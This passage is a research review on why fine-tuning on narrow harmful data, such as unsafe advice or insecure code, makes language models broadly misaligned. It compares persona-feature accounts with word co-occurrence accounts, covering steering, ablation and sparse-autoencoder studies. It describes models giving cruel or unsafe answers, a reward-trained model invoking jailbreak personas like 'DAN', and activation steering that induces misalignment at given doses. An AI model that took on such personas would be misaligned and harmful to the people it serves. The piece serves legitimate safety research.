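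Some of that drop was probably chance, because texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower the second time. But plain rewrites of the texts and lists of their consequences reduced priming less in PaLM-2, so the preparation itself seems to matter. This makes keyword probability a plausible cause of priming, not just a sign of it. That is consistent with both explanations, as is inoculation prompting, because a model has less to learn from a word it already expects.

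In another experiment, the researchers trained the models and then undid the largest 8 percent of the weight changes. The models retained the text, but priming fell by a median of 96 percent in PaLM-2, about 70 percent in Gemma and about 50 percent in Llama. So how well a model has learned a text doesn't determine how far the update spreads.

Surprise isn't sufficient for priming either. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained models on five invented facts, including that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. Afterwards the model also used 79 for the running speed of mammals. Sensible texts containing the same keywords primed significantly less than the invented facts, and so did versions of the facts with most of the words in random order.

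The keywords in the jumbled version were presumably at least as unexpected as those in the coherent version, so a forecast based on surprise alone would be wrong here. The jumbled version also kept nearly the same words close together, so an explanation based only on which words appear near each other would be wrong too. A statistical explanation that includes word order still fits the result, because scrambling the sentence destroys phrases such as "79 million years ago". The evidence covers only five facts and mostly one model, PaLM-8B, so I'd treat it as a useful hint.

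### Paris, Munich and the crab

Priming involves a single word, but most disputed cases of fine-tuning generalization involve many examples with something in common. Mehri and Schütze (2026) study such cases using facts in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They call a fact "active" if a model can build new learning on it and "inert" if the model can only recall it.

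They start from a relation the model has already learned, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replace each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places. The training sentences describe a novel in which a book called the Breviary gives every entry an animal emblem, so the model learns, for example, that the emblem of Paris shows the crab. No training sentence mentions continents or the rule that connects them to animals. Finally, they test whether the model assigns the crab to Munich, which was not in the training data.

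Each model trains on every fact 80 times, in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth wording. Every model reached perfect accuracy on the places it was trained on, so errors on a new place such as Munich can't be due to a failure to learn a trained one such as Paris. Generalization is the share of new places for which the correct animal scores highest among the animals in use, with every continent weighted equally.

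The forecast comes from a linear probe on the model before fine-tuning. The researchers give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and take its activation h at the last token of the place name. They first reduce this activation to 16 coordinates:

z_k = v_k·(h − μ)/σ_k

Here μ is the average activation, v_k is the k-th direction along which the activations vary most, and σ_k is their standard deviation along it. The probe turns the 16 coordinates into a probability for each continent, using softmax(Wz + b). The researchers fit it on nine tenths of the training places and test it on the remaining tenth, repeating until every training place has a prediction from a probe that was not fitted on it. They select the layer with an inner round of the same procedure. "Pre-linearity" is the probe's accuracy, again with every continent counting equally, minus the accuracy of always guessing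 the most common answer.

This calculation excludes the places used for the final test. Mehri and Schütze also fixed the number of coordinates and the strength of the probe's regularization in advance, so they could not have tuned the probe to match the results.

They applied the method to 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, they correlated Pre-linearity with Generalization across the relations, first alone and then controlling for other properties of each relation.

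| Controlled for | Correlation, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| how well the model recalls the original answers | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| number of different answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| number of training subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| frequency of the subjects in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| all four together | 0.70 to 0.82 |

These correlations are strong for this field. How well a model recalled the original answers was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for Pre-linearity.

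A linear probe can learn to output "crab" as easily as "Europe", so changing the labels makes no difference to it. Pre-linearity is therefore the score of a very simple learner on nearly the same task. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model tends to succeed and fail on the same relations as this simple learner.

If the model had worked in two stages, by recalling that Munich is in Europe and then looking up Europe's animal, recall should have been the better predictor. It wasn't, so a model may be able to state a fact when asked and still have no representation of it that new training can use. For the concept-level explanation, this means that a model can know a fact about many things without having one variable for it.

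### What the wrong answers show

The errors on individual places support the same conclusion. If a fine-tuned model gives Munich the zebra, reversing the random labelling shows that the model has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze did this for 37,571 errors and compared the implied answers with those of the probe and the original model.

When several possible explanations predicted the same wrong answer, the credit was split equally among them. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 21.5 percent of the errors. To estimate how much of this was coincidence, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, and the share fell to 8.8 percent. The three answers that the original model scored highest received credit for 11.5 percent of the errors, or 7.3 percent after shuffling. The probe therefore accounts for more of the errors than the original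 model's answers do, even after allowing for coincidence, but it is credited with only about a fifth of them.

The shuffling is a sensible control, because a fine-tuned model may favour one animal for reasons unrelated to the place. The analysis also answers the objection that the correlations might arise simply because some relations are easier than others for any learner, which would raise both scores. An easy relation wouldn't explain why the probe and the fine-tuned model put the same town on the same wrong continent.

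### What the random labels exclude

The model could not have learned from its pretraining text that Munich goes with crabs rather than zebras, because the researchers assigned the animals at random. A few cities may well appear near one animal more often than another, but such associations are as likely to hurt as to help. The researchers also removed any label closely related in meaning to a relation's subjects or answers. Repeating the experiment on one model with new random assignments gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, and using labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, gave 0.91 to 0.93.

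A direct association between Munich and the crab therefore can't explain the result. The model must be using something that connects Munich with Paris and the other European places. This is an advantage over the insecure-code experiments, where nobody knows how often bad code and cruel advice appear on the same page.

But two other direct associations remain. Munich and Paris often appear together, in airline timetables, football results and histories of Europe. On the direct-count claim, training on Paris should therefore affect Munich, and random labels don't prevent that. Munich also appears with the word "Europe", and a model may represent a place's continent clearly because the place often appears with the continent's name.

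Cities that often appear in text with cities from another continent could help with the first of these. Algiers, for example, may appear with Paris more often than with Nairobi because of French colonial history. If so, direct counts predict that the model gives Algiers the European animal, while a variable for the continent predicts the African one. Researchers could use counts to select such cities and then check which animal the fine-tuned models give.

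### The missing pair counts

The study's frequency control doesn't account for either association. For each relation, Mehri and Schütze counted how often the subjects appeared in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, took the logarithm of each count plus one, and averaged the results. This measures how often the text mentions Munich, but not how often Munich appears with "Europe" or with Paris. The paper reports no control for subject–answer pairs in its main text or its ten appendices.

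This matters because Merullo and colleagues had already found that such joint appearances predict a relation's linearity better than subject frequency does.

It's possible to estimate how much damage the missing control could do. If x is Pre-linearity, y is Generalization and c is the pair count, the correlation between x and y after controlling for c is

r(xy·c) = [r(xy) − r(xc)·r(yc)] / √[(1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²)]

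If r(xy) is 0.90, a typical value in the study, and r(xc) is 0.82, a value taken from Merullo and colleagues, the partial correlation can't fall below about 0.65, whatever the value of r(yc). It could reach zero only if r(xc), the correlation between pair counts and Pre-linearity, were 0.90 or more.

This estimate is rough because the figure of 0.82 comes from different models, different relations and a different measure of linearity, and because the calculation leaves out the other controls. But it suggests that controlling for pair counts would weaken the correlation without removing it. The omission should be corrected, but it doesn't seem to invalidate the result. For OLMo 3, one of the 11 models, researchers could count the pairs in the Olmo family's public pretraining text.

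Some of the relations come close to avoiding the problem. Mehri and Schütze built six relations on a shared set of 300 towns, and four of these sort the towns into bands by latitude, longitude, elevation or population. The answer for Kiruna, a small town in Sweden, is "lowest population (150 to 39,653)". Probably no web page contained that phrase next to Kiruna before the study, so the direct subject–answer count is essentially zero. A strong result on these relations would have to come from indirect evidence about the towns. Four relations are too few to calculate a useful correlation from them alone, but researchers could easily invent many more bands.

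Even a perfect control for pair counts would leave the result hard to interpret. If frequent pairs produce clear linear representations, and those representations then guide fine-tuning, controlling for pair counts would remove part of a real effect. A lower correlation would therefore not prove that the representation played no role. If the correlation survived, that would be evidence only against direct co-occurrence as the explanation. The structure claim and the concept claim coincide in the simple embedding model, so we would expect the study's main result equally under either claim.

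### Harm rates on a common line

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a regular pattern in how harmful behaviour and personas spread, which neither of the forecasts above covers. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and separately on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour in the training domain and in other domains.

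They plot these rates after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. The finding is that the transformed rates fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions would then give them to about 21 percent of the home-repair questions. If its medical rate rose to 84 percent, its home-repair rate would rise to about 42 percent.

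For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba models, although Falcon Mamba has a different architecture. For unsafe medical advice and home repairs, the line explained 97 percent of the variation. Changing the learning rate, training time or weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. These changes could reduce harm in other domains, but mainly by making the model learn less from the training.

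This method requires training the model and measuring its behaviour in one domain to predict its behaviour in another, so it isn't strictly a forecast from before training. It also needs other models to fit the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's behaviour from lines fitted to the other four, the median share of variation explained was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the held-out model's own average. OLMo was an exception in one case, with a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

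The learning rates covered six orders of magnitude, so some runs presumably left the model almost unchanged and others changed it greatly. A cluster of points at each end can make a straight line fit well even if the points in between follow it less closely. A stricter scoring method taken from Betley and colleagues also produced approximately straight lines, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. That method labelled 4.3 percent of a large set of answers unsafe, compared with 25.4 percent for the researchers' own method.

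### Whether either explanation predicts the line

A single variable for ill will would produce a line like this. Suppose that each answer in domain d has a harm score, that the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_d, and that an answer is unsafe if its score is above zero. If training of strength t moves the average score from a_d to a_d + b_d·t, then

Φ⁻¹(rate in d) = (a_d + b_d·t)/σ_d

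This is linear in t, and the same is true of the other domain. Plotting one domain against the other therefore gives a straight line whose slope depends on how sensitive each domain is to training.

In this derivation, t could be the amount of training just as well as ill will, with b_d measuring how closely the words and texts of domain d are associated with the training data. Both explanations therefore predict a line, given a bell curve and a single quantity that varies from run to run. Both can also explain why different models share the same line, just as they could explain why the datasets of Ye and colleagues often had similar effects in different models. Neither explanation predicted the slope for any pair of domains.

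Researchers first reported straight lines of this kind for accuracy in classification tasks, before research on personas began. Mukherjee and colleagues found them again when they trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The lines seem to be a fairly general property of how performance in one domain relates to performance in another.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained some models on medicine and others on extreme sports, and tested both groups on cooking and home repairs. The data could be more informative if each model's rate of harmful advice on home repairs were plotted against its rate on cooking. If training raises a single variable for ill will, and both rates depend only on that variable, the two groups should fall on the same line. If harm follows the associations between topics, they should fall on different lines. For example, training on extreme sports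 might affect advice about ladders and power tools more than advice about food, while training on medicine does the opposite. An account with several personas could probably also explain two lines, but a single line would be hard to explain by topic associations.

Restricting training to particular layers did change the slope. Training only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Training later layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons for unsafe advice, so a model could learn the medical behaviour well and still show less of it on other topics.

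Three results weigh against the idea that updates to early layers change a general concept while updates to late layers change only the wording of particular answers. The slope for sycophancy hardly depended on the layer. The slope in the Wikipedia task did depend on the layer, although that task involves no persona. Adding a misalignment direction to a Qwen model's activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a concept direction most easily produces unsafe answers are therefore not the layers where training spreads them furthest.

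## Experiments that add or remove concept directions

Unlike forecasts, interventions on activations can test what causes a model's behaviour. If adding or removing one direction in the activations changes what the model does, then that direction, or something that overlaps with it, affects the behaviour. These experiments are the main evidence for persona explanations of emergent misalignment.

### How researchers find the directions

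The simplest method compares two sets of activations. Researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers that show a trait, such as cruelty, and again while it gives answers that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Anthropic's persona vectors are differences of this kind, and they can be extracted automatically from just a plain-language description of a trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Soligo et al. calculate a misalignment vector the same way, from misaligned and aligned answers. To steer a model with such a vector v, researchers replace each activation h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. To ablate the direction, they replace h with h − (h·v)v/‖v‖², which removes the component of h along v.

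Cruel answers differ from kind ones in their wording as well as their intent, so v will usually contain some of both.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a trait first. It is a separate network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each amount fᵢ is zero or positive. In a common version, training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …, so most of the amounts are zero for any given word. Researchers call each of these units a feature. There are too many features to interpret by hand, so a second language model usually reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short label for it.

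Researchers can study fine-tuning with model diffing. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, then rank the features by how much their average activation rose.

### Toxic and sarcastic personas

OpenAI's evidence for a misaligned persona comes from this procedure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They used 44 questions to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features that looked most promising. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent.

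The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The rise in this feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in all the training domains the researchers examined. The feature responds strongly to quotations from dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character.

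Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and they cause different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while a satire feature does increase falsehoods. Models trained on obviously bad advice show more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and give more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. If fine-tuning changes concepts here, it changes several, and "malice" does not describe the whole set well.

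Some interventions suggest that the model gained a villainous character, while others suggest that it lost its usual one. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models was one for the helpful assistant. Adding it back reduced their misalignment score to below 1 percent, a stronger effect than steering any other feature had.

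Some evidence about what these features represent comes from models' written reasoning rather than their activations. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a well-known jailbreak. This fits the persona account, but such names also appear online beside answers that break the rules, so an association between the two could also produce them.

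In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model received only a score for each of its own answers, so the result shows that broad misalignment doesn't require harmful text written by someone else. Wang and colleagues infer that the general behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo et al. report cosine similarities above 0.8 between misalignment vectors from differently trained models, and one vector re-aligned models trained on different datasets. However, as the format experiments showed, directions from advice and code can be much less alike. The results also left open why a model trained on bad medical advice learns something broader when it could learn only to give bad medical advice.

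The researchers found that the model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but only when training penalizes any change in its predictions outside medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. In an early online account of the experiments, the best result was bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions, with no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

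The general solution reached a lower training loss with smaller weights, and random changes to those weights degraded it less. One explanation suggested in an online discussion of the work is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that its mistakes add heavily to its loss. As an invented example, suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 80 percent, while a narrow model gives it 90 percent on nine questions out of ten but only 5 percent on the tenth, which it fails to recognize as medical. The narrow model has the higher average probability, 81.5 percent, but its average loss is 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the general model, because logarithmic loss rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

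The four-word table of doctor, nurse, guitar and drum gives a similar result from co-occurrence counts alone, so these findings don't necessarily show a concept of general misalignment. If we keep the embeddings fixed at full dimension and train a readout to raise the score of "doctor" by 1, the smallest set of weights that does this has length 1. It also raises "nurse" by 0.6 and lowers each instrument by 0.4. The narrow solution, which raises "doctor" and leaves the other three words unchanged, needs weights of length 1.29 because it has to counteract the associations in the table.

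The efficiency result therefore explains why training tends to use a broad direction that already exists, but not what pretraining made that direction represent. Soligo et al. acknowledge that they offer hypotheses about pretraining but ran no pretraining experiments.

### Training a model without its persona directions

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without them. Casademunt and colleagues published the method in 2025 and used it to reduce misalignment by about a factor of ten, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They found the directions through a comparison with a fine-tuned model, so they needed a misaligned model first.

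Nadaf, an independent researcher, instead extracted the directions before any harmful fine-tuning, in a preprint that covers only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote a response to a question under a neutral system prompt. It then read that response twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. The response tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations couldn't come from what the response said.

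The extraction rules out the wording of the answers as a surface explanation, but the difference in activations could still come from the wording of the system prompts. A language model carries information forward from earlier words, and "reckless" and "harmful" appear in only one of the two prompts. If those words made associated words more likely later, the difference in activations would include that effect too.

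Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, keeping four directions that span a subspace for each domain. The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The persona subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. Subspaces from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, so overlap alone doesn't distinguish a persona from a writing style.

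A better test is whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. Nadaf combined the four domains into a shared core for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped with the style core by only 0.182 and with the topic core by 0.097, so it is mostly separate from style, though part of it is measurably stylistic. Nadaf notes that constructing either contrast differently might move the boundary between them, so the result applies to these particular contrasts and not to persona and style in general.

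In the main experiment, Nadaf removed a version of the persona subspace at three middle layers while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then stopped removing it before testing. In other experiments, Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, or prevented the weight updates from moving along it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed during training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
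| Random subspace removed during training | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed after training | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed after training | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.7% | 26.6% |

The first row appears to clearly favor a shared variable over separate associations. Before the intervention, 58 of the 83 groups of test questions produced some misaligned answers, and afterward none did.

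But the risky financial advice disappeared as well. On questions close to the training data, the ordinary fine-tuned model behaved as trained in 90.2 percent of its answers, and the model trained without the subspace did so in none. The broad misalignment may therefore be missing only because the model never learned the narrow behaviour it would have generalized from. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this loss in advance, reports that the experiment failed to meet it, and adds that the removal may have taken away the model's capacity to represent a bad character. The measures of narrow behaviour and broad misalignment also come from the same alignment scores, so an intervention that raises all the scores will make both disappear from the results.

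Restoring the subspace at test time could also explain the zero. The model was fine-tuned with the subspace removed, so it may have learned something harmful that the restored activations then suppressed, much as behaviour tied to a training prompt disappears when the prompt is removed. Testing the same model with the subspace still removed would check this.

Removing the subspace after training had a less dramatic effect that is easier to interpret. It eliminated about a third of the misalignment in a finished model, which suggests that the rest depends on other mechanisms, though Nadaf notes that the intervention may simply be weaker at that stage. Other research cited in the preprint also points to alternative mechanisms: when researchers merely penalized a model for moving along a trait direction during training, it learned the trait along other directions.

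Nadaf also injected the leading persona direction into the original model, which had received no harmful training. A dose of 0.10, meaning the injected vector was one-tenth as long as a typical activation, had no effect. Doses of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 produced misaligned answers 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent of the time, and nearly all of the answers were coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these doses. At 0.50, fewer than 5 percent of the answers were still coherent.

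### The first gradient step

The same preprint examines what fine-tuning does at its very first step. For each test question, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length and defined a margin:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The gradient of M is the change in weights that would increase this preference fastest. The first step of Adam, a standard optimizer, follows the sign of the training gradient, so Nadaf could calculate the cosine between that step and the gradient of M before training. A positive cosine means the first step pushes the model towards the misaligned answers.

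| Source of the weight change | Cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code for a security class | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with scrambled targets | 0.0317 |
| Finished misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The insecure-code dataset and its security-class version contain identical code, and the difference between them favours the persona account. The difference was positive in 69 percent of the 75 question groups, although it is only about 7 percent of the level they share. Because the calculation uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the difference can't arise just because the security-class examples have lower loss and produce smaller updates. The requests are still worded differently, so this is evidence about intent only to the extent that the original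 control was.

The other rows are evidence against reading a positive cosine as a sign of malice. Harmless chat and insecure code with scrambled targets both push the model towards misaligned answers more than the original insecure code does. Scrambling keeps the code's tokens but breaks the link between each prompt and its answer. Most of the push must come from something that insecure code shares with ordinary text, and Nadaf doesn't know what that is.

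The small effect of intent also failed to appear in behaviour. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time and the security-class models 4.5 to 8.0 percent, whereas an effect of intent should make the rate higher in the insecure-code models. The control result that first suggested an inference about intent doesn't reproduce in this model.

Nadaf still concludes that fine-tuning draws on an existing representation of the author. The preprint's rival explanation is that broad changes are a by-product of optimization, because directions that serve the narrow task happen to govern other behaviour too. This by-product explanation is different from the surface-statistical one. Nadaf also suggests that models represent authors because an author's traits occur together in text across subjects, and a defender of co-occurrence structure would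 accept that regularity.

### Tracing features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text such features correspond to. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice and selected about 30 features in each, mostly by their labels. Adding a feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" to an aligned Gemma 3 27B model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Harmful fine-tuning had produced at most 35 percent misaligned answers.

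That feature was exceptional, and only about a fifth of the selected features had any such effect. The researchers also steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most after fine-tuning. These random features produced average misalignment of 0.06 percent in Gemma 2, 0.06 percent in Llama and 0.20 percent in Qwen, compared with 4.63, 2.22 and 3.28 percent for the selected features. This is a more demanding control than a random direction, because the model uses all of these features and fine-tuning had strengthened them. The difference between the two groups suggests that the labels are informative, even if they are wrong about most individual features.

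The features that best induced misalignment weren't always the best at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest inducing feature failed to re-align the misaligned models across domains. If a single variable controlled misalignment, the feature that induced it when added should also have suppressed it when subtracted.

Vetter and colleagues traced the features by running the models on one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranking the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents for some features were about villains, domination and manipulation. Features related to sarcasm responded to a mocking tone across very different subjects, and for some of these features no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. Direct co-occurrence between topic words does not easily explain this spread, though irony has its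 own stock phrases. The researchers note that the corpus is only a stand-in for the models' training text, and that a model need not have learned a feature from the pages that activate it.

They then trained models on these pages. With the raw text, 21 of 23 features rose as expected, but the models tended to produce web-like text instead of answers. For three features, the researchers cleaned up the pages and paired each with a suitable user question. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58 percent, in a model that was incoherent 32 percent of the time. Synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages reached 10.42 percent with under 10 percent incoherence. Pairs based on random pages reached 3.96 percent in the same model, so the content of the pages matters, but only when it is in the right format.

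This result weakens one defence of the persona account, which is that human-written documents fail to cause broad misalignment merely because they show somebody else behaving badly. If that were the reason, presenting the documents as the assistant's own answers should have caused broad misalignment, and it didn't. The defence could still be right, because a blog post makes a strange reply and the models may never have treated it as one. Wang and colleagues likewise found little broad misalignment after training on human-written data, unless the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

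In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. This may be an early warning, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it also means that activity in the feature isn't enough by itself to produce misalignment.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

A direction may not represent villainy even if adding it makes a model's answers villainous. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give a simple example of how a concept label can mislead. One feature they examined in Llama 3.1 8B, labeled "references to coffee", responds to the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket"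 instead.

A steering test that used only sentences about coffee would presumably have confirmed the label, because the feature does affect whether the model writes "coffee". Only a case in which the spelling occurs without the concept, or the concept without the spelling, shows that the feature tracks the spelling. Another feature, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese, as a concept feature should, but the two labels don't reflect this difference.

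Ronge and colleagues chose a few features as illustrations and did not estimate how many labels are wrong. The toxic persona feature is probably not mislabeled in this simple way, since Wang and colleagues note that the tokens activating such features often have no obvious connection with the label. But a direction could still track a pattern of vocabulary across a whole passage, which would be much harder to notice than four shared letters.

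An intervention shows that later parts of the network respond to a change along a direction, but not which property of the text normally produces that change. A direction that comes entirely from co-occurrence counts passes both tests in word embeddings, and might well pass them in a language model.

Steering can also work with an inaccurate direction. Suppose that Nadaf's persona direction represents ill will and that a researcher injects a different direction whose cosine with it is two-thirds. A dose of 0.30 then contributes 0.20 along the persona direction. If the rest of the vector had no effect, this would produce misaligned answers 5.6 percent of the time, and a dose of 0.45 would produce them as often as in Nadaf's strongest result, provided that the answers remained coherent. A researcher who found the wrong direction first could therefore still report a dose-dependent causal effect.

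Random directions are a weak control because they barely overlap with any given direction. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.014, so a dose of 0.30 along a random direction adds only about 0.004 along the given one. The removal experiments have a related problem. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison therefore can't distinguish the effect of removing this particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses heavily, and that the control that would separate them is missing.

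### A control based on counts

A fair alternative to the persona direction would be derived from the pretraining text. Researchers would need a model whose pretraining text is public, such as Olmo, and a large set of passages. Before fine-tuning, they would score each passage by how much more strongly its words are associated, in the pretraining text, with the planned fine-tuning examples than with a harmless version of those examples. People would separately judge whether the speaker in each passage means harm.

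The researchers could then calculate two directions from the same model:

v(association) = mean(h, high association) − mean(h, low association)

v(intent) = mean(h, harmful intent) − mean(h, harmless intent)

For the first, both groups would contain the same share of speakers who intend harm. For the second, both would have the same average association score. If the fine-tuning data were risky financial advice, a bank's leaflet about investment fraud would have a high association score but no intent to harm. A story in which a witch offers a girl a poisoned apple would have a low score, but the witch intends harm.

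The intent and association directions would have to account for similar shares of the model's activations, and the researchers would inject them at equal strengths and remove them during and after training. The intent direction should produce nearly all of the effect if a concept is responsible, whereas the association direction should produce at least as much of it as the intent direction if the update spreads along associations. The researchers would also need to confirm that the model still learned the narrow task, since otherwise a successful removal would leave the same doubt as Nadaf's.

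If the researchers count only word pairs, they should easily find passages where association and intent disagree, but such passages will become scarce as the counts cover longer phrases and whole kinds of document. The experiment would then show how much a statistical explanation has to include before its predictions rarely differ from those of a concept-level explanation.

The main results in this research compare persona directions with random directions or random features, not with directions calculated from corpus counts. Nadaf's style and topic subspaces are closer to a suitable comparison because they reflect contrasts within the same model, but the preprint compares only their geometry with that of the persona subspace. Removing and injecting these two subspaces in the same way as the persona subspace would be an easy first step, because Nadaf has already extracted them.

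## Tests that set category membership against association strength

Researchers can also compare the two explanations without looking inside the model. They train the model on examples that fit both, then test it on items where the two explanations predict different answers.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on the statement that dolphins have a torvic gland, an invented organ. They then ask the model whether other animals have the gland, choosing animals that vary in whether they are mammals, like dolphins, and in how often the pretraining text mentions them together with dolphins.

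| | Often mentioned with dolphins | Seldom mentioned with dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | whale | bat |
| Not a mammal | shark | gecko |

If fine-tuning changes a variable for mammals, the model should now answer that whales and bats have the gland, whereas if the update follows direct co-occurrence, it should answer that whales and sharks do. Both explanations predict the same answers for whales and geckos, so these two animals serve as controls. If the model answers that whales lack the gland, it hasn't generalized at all, and if it answers that geckos have it, it may have learned only to answer yes. Researchers should also ask every question before training and measure the change, because a model may be more likely to agree with any statement about sharks.

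Real results will probably be mixed. For example, the log-odds of a yes, averaged over training runs, might rise by 3.0 for whales, 2.0 for bats, 1.5 for sharks and 0.5 for geckos. Being a mammal would then add 1.5, and being often mentioned with dolphins would add 1.0. The model may be using both category and association for every animal, but the same averages would appear if some runs followed the category and others followed the associations. Telling these two explanations apart requires the results of each run.

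Sharks could also gain because they share a different concept with dolphins, large sea animals, so the choice of property matters. A gland is the kind of thing that mammals might have in common. If the invented property were a way of hunting, a sensible person might well extend it to sharks before bats, and that should not count against the concept-level explanation.

### The same argument about people

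Psychologists have long argued about a similar question, whether people rely on categories or only on shared features when they extend a new property from one animal to another. Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will expect sparrows to have them too, and will be less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Rips (1975), who showed that such judgements follow similarity rather than logical entailment. Osherson and colleagues (1990) proposed that a conclusion is stronger when the two animals are alike, and also when the first is a good representative of the category that includes both. Sloman (1993) explained the judgements without categories, proposing that a new property carries over to the extent that the two animals share features.

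Sloman later found that people who agree that penguins are birds still extend a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, so category membership alone can't explain the difference.

Sloman's account relies on features such as having wings, which aren't associations between words, so it differs from the surface-statistical explanation. The experimental method still carries over to language models. These experimenters used properties that nobody had heard of, so that answers could only come from what people knew about the animals. They couldn't find out what each person had read or heard about robins over a lifetime, but researchers can search a language model's pretraining text for mentions of robins if that text is public.

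### Grammar against the word "the"

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the crossed design to fine-tuned language models. Their Mixed Signals Generalization Set has 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two groups. In one task, every training sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences in the second group have neither. A model can learn to sort them by the grammatical form of the main verb or by looking for "the". Each test sentence has one of these features but not the other.

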